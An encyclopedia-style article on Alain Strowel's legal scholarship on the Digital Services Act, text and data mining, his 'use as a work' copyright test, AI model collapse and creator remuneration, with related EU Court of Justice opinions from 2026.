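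Strowel's latest documented work on platforms was for a January 2025 study day in Brussels on how the Digital Services Act works in practice. He sat on its scientific committee and, according to the programme in UCLouvain's *European Legal Lab in IP, Technology, Information and Communication*, spoke on a panel about fake news, information warfare and foreign interference. Shortly before, a Romanian court had annulled the first round of a presidential election over an alleged Russian operation on TikTok. Other panels discussed how platforms, out-of-court bodies and judges should share decisions about online speech, and how the European Commission should supervise the platforms. The programme lists only topics and speakers, so it is unclear how well Strowel thinks the act is working.

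## Artificial intelligence and payment for authors

Strowel wrote about artificial intelligence before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2020 he and Christophe Lazaro, a colleague at UCLouvain, edited *Des véhicules autonomes à l'intelligence artificielle*, a collection on law, politics and ethics. Around the same time, he wrote a blog post on the European Commission's white paper and a study of AI in the creative sectors. He also spoke about AI in those sectors with Sari Depreeuw and Luc Desaunettes-Barbero, at an event listed in UCLouvain's *AI technologies in the field of creative industries*.

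An undated post on Strowel's IPdigIT page opens with the remark that AI tools rely on data, though different applications use different kinds. In 2021 he wanted to make it easier for developers to use that data, and by 2025 he wanted the people who create it to be paid.

### Text and data mining

*Text and data mining* (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. It raises copyright questions because a computer usually has to copy the material first. In *Ensuring Text and Data Mining*, Ducato and Strowel (2021) cite BlueDot, a project that analysed about 100,000 news reports a day in 65 languages. By comparing them with flight records, it warned of the coronavirus outbreak before the World Health Organization did. Rossana Ducato, then a lecturer in Aberdeen, and Strowel had made much the same argument in an earlier book chapter, *Artificial intelligence and text and data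 mining*.

Two exceptions in the EU's 2019 copyright directive permit this copying. Article 3 covers research organisations, libraries, museums and archives that mine for scientific research, and publishers cannot override it by contract. Article 4 covers anyone, including companies, for any purpose, but rightholders can *opt out*, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Both exceptions apply only to material that the miner can lawfully access.

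Ducato and Strowel thought the exceptions were too narrow and might stifle AI in Europe. Ducato drafted most of the detailed criticism, though both endorse the whole paper. A university that can't afford a journal subscription gains nothing from Article 3. Without machine-readable notices, someone mining thousands of websites would have to read the terms of each one. Publishers were also using technical barriers. A survey by library associations found that some publishers had suspended a whole campus's access to paid subscriptions, and some had asked for extra money.

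Some predictive algorithms had discriminated against minorities because their training data came mostly from white people. Ducato and Strowel argued that freer data mining could reduce this kind of bias. They also suggested that member states consider a broader exception for commercial developers, so that national businesses would not fall behind foreign competitors.

Ducato and Strowel saw little need for payment. The directive's preamble says that countries should not compensate rightholders for text and data mining by researchers, because the harm is minimal. Ducato and Strowel would extend this case by case to mining under Article 4, for example where the miner has no commercial purpose or does not compete directly with the rightholder. The question of competition became more important later, because a company whose model generates novels competes with novelists.

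### Using a work "as a work"

In his own part of the paper, Strowel asks whether mining needs an exception at all. The *reproduction right*, the exclusive right to make copies, applies in EU law to copies "by any means and in any form". Computers constantly make copies, many of which have no value in themselves. In Strowel's view, copyright grew to cover them largely because technology changed, and this growth conflicts with copyright's original purpose of spreading knowledge.

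Strowel's solution, which he first set out in a 2018 chapter, is to treat a copy as infringing only if someone uses the work as a work and a public perceives it as one. He points out that the right to communicate a work already requires a public, and that in EU design law the test is the impression a product makes on an informed user. The copyright directives define reproduction but do not specify when a reproduction infringes, so he thinks there is room to add this condition.

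American courts can reach a similar result through fair use. In the Google Books case, the appeals court stressed that Google had copied the books to provide information about them. Strowel cites the judgment in support and argues that his test would give Europe the same outcome without a fair use clause.

Fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe, and judges weigh several factors, including the effect on the market for the original. Under Strowel's test, the copying does not infringe in the first place, so judges need not consider its effect on the market. This would make the law more predictable for developers but less dependent on the effect on authors' incomes. The opt-out would also lose most of its effect in copyright, since owners cannot reserve a right that does not cover the use. Contracts, technical locks and the separate EU right in databases could still restrict mining.

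Suppose a linguist copies 10,000 novels to count how often each word appears. Nobody reads the copies, and the resulting table contains none of the novelists' prose. The linguist does not infringe under Strowel's test and would probably also have a good fair use defence.

A company might instead copy the same novels to train a model that writes novels. No public reads these training copies either. Strowel also says that mining leaves a work's expressive features unused. This is true of counting words, but a model that writes fiction has to learn from how novelists build sentences and handle dialogue. The training would still be lawful under his test as he words it, because infringement requires both a use of the work as a work and a public. The company would be liable only if its model gave users recognisable passages.

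The test therefore suits the linguist better than the novelists, who would have no claim against a model that learned from their craft without quoting them. In 2021 Strowel was mainly thinking of search, plagiarism checks and disease surveillance, but he cited a warning by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that American courts might deny fair use to machine learning because it copies whole databases for commercial ends. Novelists have somewhat more hope under fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a judge in California ruled for Meta but thought that large numbers of competing machine-written books could often defeat a fair use defence.

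### From mining to "theft"

After ChatGPT's release, the disputes shifted to *scraping*, the automated collection of material from websites. *ChatGPT and Generative AI Tools*, a four-page opinion by Strowel (2023), reviews the debate and the court cases in the EU and the United States, including the role of the mining exception and the opt-out. Its subtitle, "Theft of Intellectual Labor?", leaves the answer open, but in 2025 he cited the piece next to a Flemish newspaper article whose headline called the matter the biggest intellectual hold-up in history.

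The word "theft" is hard to reconcile with the "as a work" test. If training does not use a work as a work, a scraper takes nothing that copyright protects, and there is nothing to opt out of. The two positions are consistent only if the wrong is something other than a breach of the reproduction right, such as building a competing product from other people's labour without paying them. Such a wrong would justify payment more readily than a ban.

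In 2025 Strowel and François Wéry published *L'Intelligence Artificielle pour les juristes* ("Artificial intelligence for lawyers"). The book also covers the business side of AI, and Strowel cites its account of the sharp rise in investment in AI companies after ChatGPT's release.

### Do models need human authors?

Strowel makes his main case for payment in *The risks of AI slop and AI model collapse* (Strowel, 2025), published in an issue of the review *Pin Code* dated 2025 that went online in January 2026. The article starts from two problems. *AI slop* is low-quality machine-made material that spreads online. His examples include junk articles in Google News, machine-written posts on LinkedIn and Medium, and Meta's plans for social networks with AI-generated users. Developers collect training data from some of the same places. Meta trains on what people share publicly on Facebook and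 Instagram unless they object, and Strowel notes that AI tools now often produce this material.

The second problem is *model collapse*, the loss of quality and variety in a model trained repeatedly on the output of other models. Strowel cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a language model on human text, trained another on the first one's output, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense.

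Strowel concludes that developers depend on varied, high-quality human work, and that copyright should give people a reason to keep producing it. He cites research showing that demand has fallen for writing jobs that AI can automate, and a survey of the declining earnings of self-employed British authors and artists. He also cites OpenAI's 2023 statement to a House of Lords committee that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material.

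The collapse argument is weaker than it first appears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that earlier experiments had mostly replaced the human data with machine output at each generation. When they kept the human data and added the machine output, their models did not collapse. They also proved that, in a simple linear model, the error under this approach stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

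Strowel cites this work too, in a note where he says that a mid-2024 study prompted his argument. He may read it as support, since it shows that human data protects a model from collapse. But the human data it used was old, so a developer with a large archive from before 2022 might avoid collapse without paying for new writing.

Other research on synthetic data has had mixed results. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that even one part of synthetic data in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that synthetic data can work well if people or software filter out the bad examples. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers use "model collapse" in several incompatible senses and that the worst scenarios rest on unrealistic assumptions. Developers have used synthetic data heavily while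 their models have kept improving, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Novels cannot be checked in any comparable way, and archives do not contain future news. The case for new human work is therefore strongest for journalism and perhaps for literature. But each developer would prefer its competitors to pay for that work, since all of them can train on it. This is a reason to make payment compulsory, even if models are not close to collapse.

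### Two rights for creators

Strowel proposes two changes to copyright. One would make exclusive rights easier to use. An illustrator may object to AI training, but a program that finds her picture on someone else's website can't identify its creator or the terms of use. Strowel wants common standards for *metadata*, the machine-readable information that identifies a work, its owner and the conditions of use. He mentions projects such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity and JPEG Trust. Earlier systems, from the late 1990s, never caught on, partly because companies developed their own closed systems. The EU's AI Act now gives developers more reason to read such data, since it requires them to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content.

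Strowel has a business interest in this part of the proposal, which he discloses in a footnote. He co-founded the Estonian company Valunode with Philippe Rixhon and is its legal counsel. Valunode is building a marketplace for rights data, where owners can declare their works and receive machine-readable certificates. Demand for such a service would probably grow if legislators followed his advice. This interest is a reason to look for independent evidence that shared metadata would work this time, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

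The other change Strowel proposes is an unwaivable remuneration right for authors and performers. Creators often transfer their exclusive rights to a publisher or producer, sometimes for a single payment. If a publisher then licenses its whole catalogue to an AI company, a novelist may get nothing. Under Strowel's proposal, the novelist would keep a claim to payment, which a collecting society would manage. He limits this right to individual creators, in line with the droit d'auteur tradition. He concedes that some collecting societies have been opaque, inefficient or even corrupt, and wants better rules for running them. He objects to supporting creators through cultural policy instead, because that would leave the state with the burden.

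Only the remuneration right fits easily with the "as a work" test, because owners can't license or refuse training if it falls outside their exclusive right. Legislators can instead attach a duty to pay to something else, such as the texts and images a model produces, which do reach a public. Strowel lists several possible routes, including a levy on output, a statutory licence and *extended collective licensing*, in which a collecting society also licenses works by people who have not joined it. Spain's culture ministry proposed extended collective licensing for AI in November 2024 but withdrew the proposal after creators objected.

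In *The forgotten creator* (2024), Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia propose a statutory right to payment for authors whose work is used to train AI. Developers would not need permission, so they could avoid thousands of negotiations, but an author who objects to AI on principle could not refuse. Strowel's proposal would let authors refuse, but it would require a much more complicated system.

In *Generative AI and author remuneration*, Martin Senftleben (2023) proposes a levy on AI systems because their output replaces human work. Collecting societies could spend the money on social and cultural funds for authors. A considerable practical advantage is that nobody would have to prove which books a model had been trained on. The drawback is that a novelist whose books were especially useful might receive no more than anyone else. Many European countries already have a similar levy on copying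 equipment to compensate authors for private copies.

Others think that EU law already permits training on lawfully accessible works unless the owner has opted out. On this view, authors who want to be paid must opt out and then negotiate. Rosati's *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training* (2025) discusses the choice between exceptions and licences, and its subtitle refers to an "inescapable licensing horizon".

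### Cases before the EU's Court of Justice

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them for users in 2023 and 2024. A Hungarian court referred four questions in April 2025. The Court held a hearing in March 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

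Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. He considers the two questions on training inadmissible, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In his view, nothing shows that Google trained on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He adds that the mining exception generally permits training. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some of his views on such hypothetical points are provisional.

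Szpunar thus allows training, but for a different reason from Strowel. He accepts that training involves reproduction but excuses it under the exception, so the opt-out still applies. He is closer to Strowel on the chatbot's answers. Anyone is free to repeat the facts in an article, but an answer may infringe if it recognisably reuses the article's wording and users no longer need the original. Like Strowel, he considers what reaches the reader. He also considers whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall or another barrier.

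Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) reports that a ruling against Google could force it to pay for such content. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can. The same doubt applies to Strowel's first change, because Google could use better metadata to identify who owns an article, but a small publisher might still have to accept whatever Google offered.

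The European Copyright Society, in which Strowel is active, has urged the Court to be cautious. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by foreign multinationals, without solving the problems of creators' consent and the distribution of revenue. The society's position is not necessarily Strowel's.

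In 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI. The resolution is not binding, and the Commission would have to propose any amendment to the 2019 directive. In July 2026 EARE (2026), an alliance that supports data mining for research, responded to a call for evidence on reviewing that directive. It opposed *rebuttable presumptions* that place a disproportionate burden of proof on developers and researchers. Under such a presumption, a court could assume that a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise.

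A Belgian case that does not concern AI may matter more for Strowel's remuneration right. A 2022 Belgian law gives authors and performers an unwaivable right to payment from streaming services and content-sharing platforms, even after they have transferred their exclusive rights. Companies including Google, Spotify and Sony Music are challenging the law. Advocate General Szpunar advised on 19 November that EU law allows such a right in principle (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026).

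He attached several conditions. The law must prevent double payment for the same use and must not block licences that cover several countries. AI companies that operate across Europe would probably demand similar protection. Rightholders must also remain free to authorise a use without charge, which would be difficult for Strowel's proposal because it depends on creators being unable to give up their payment.
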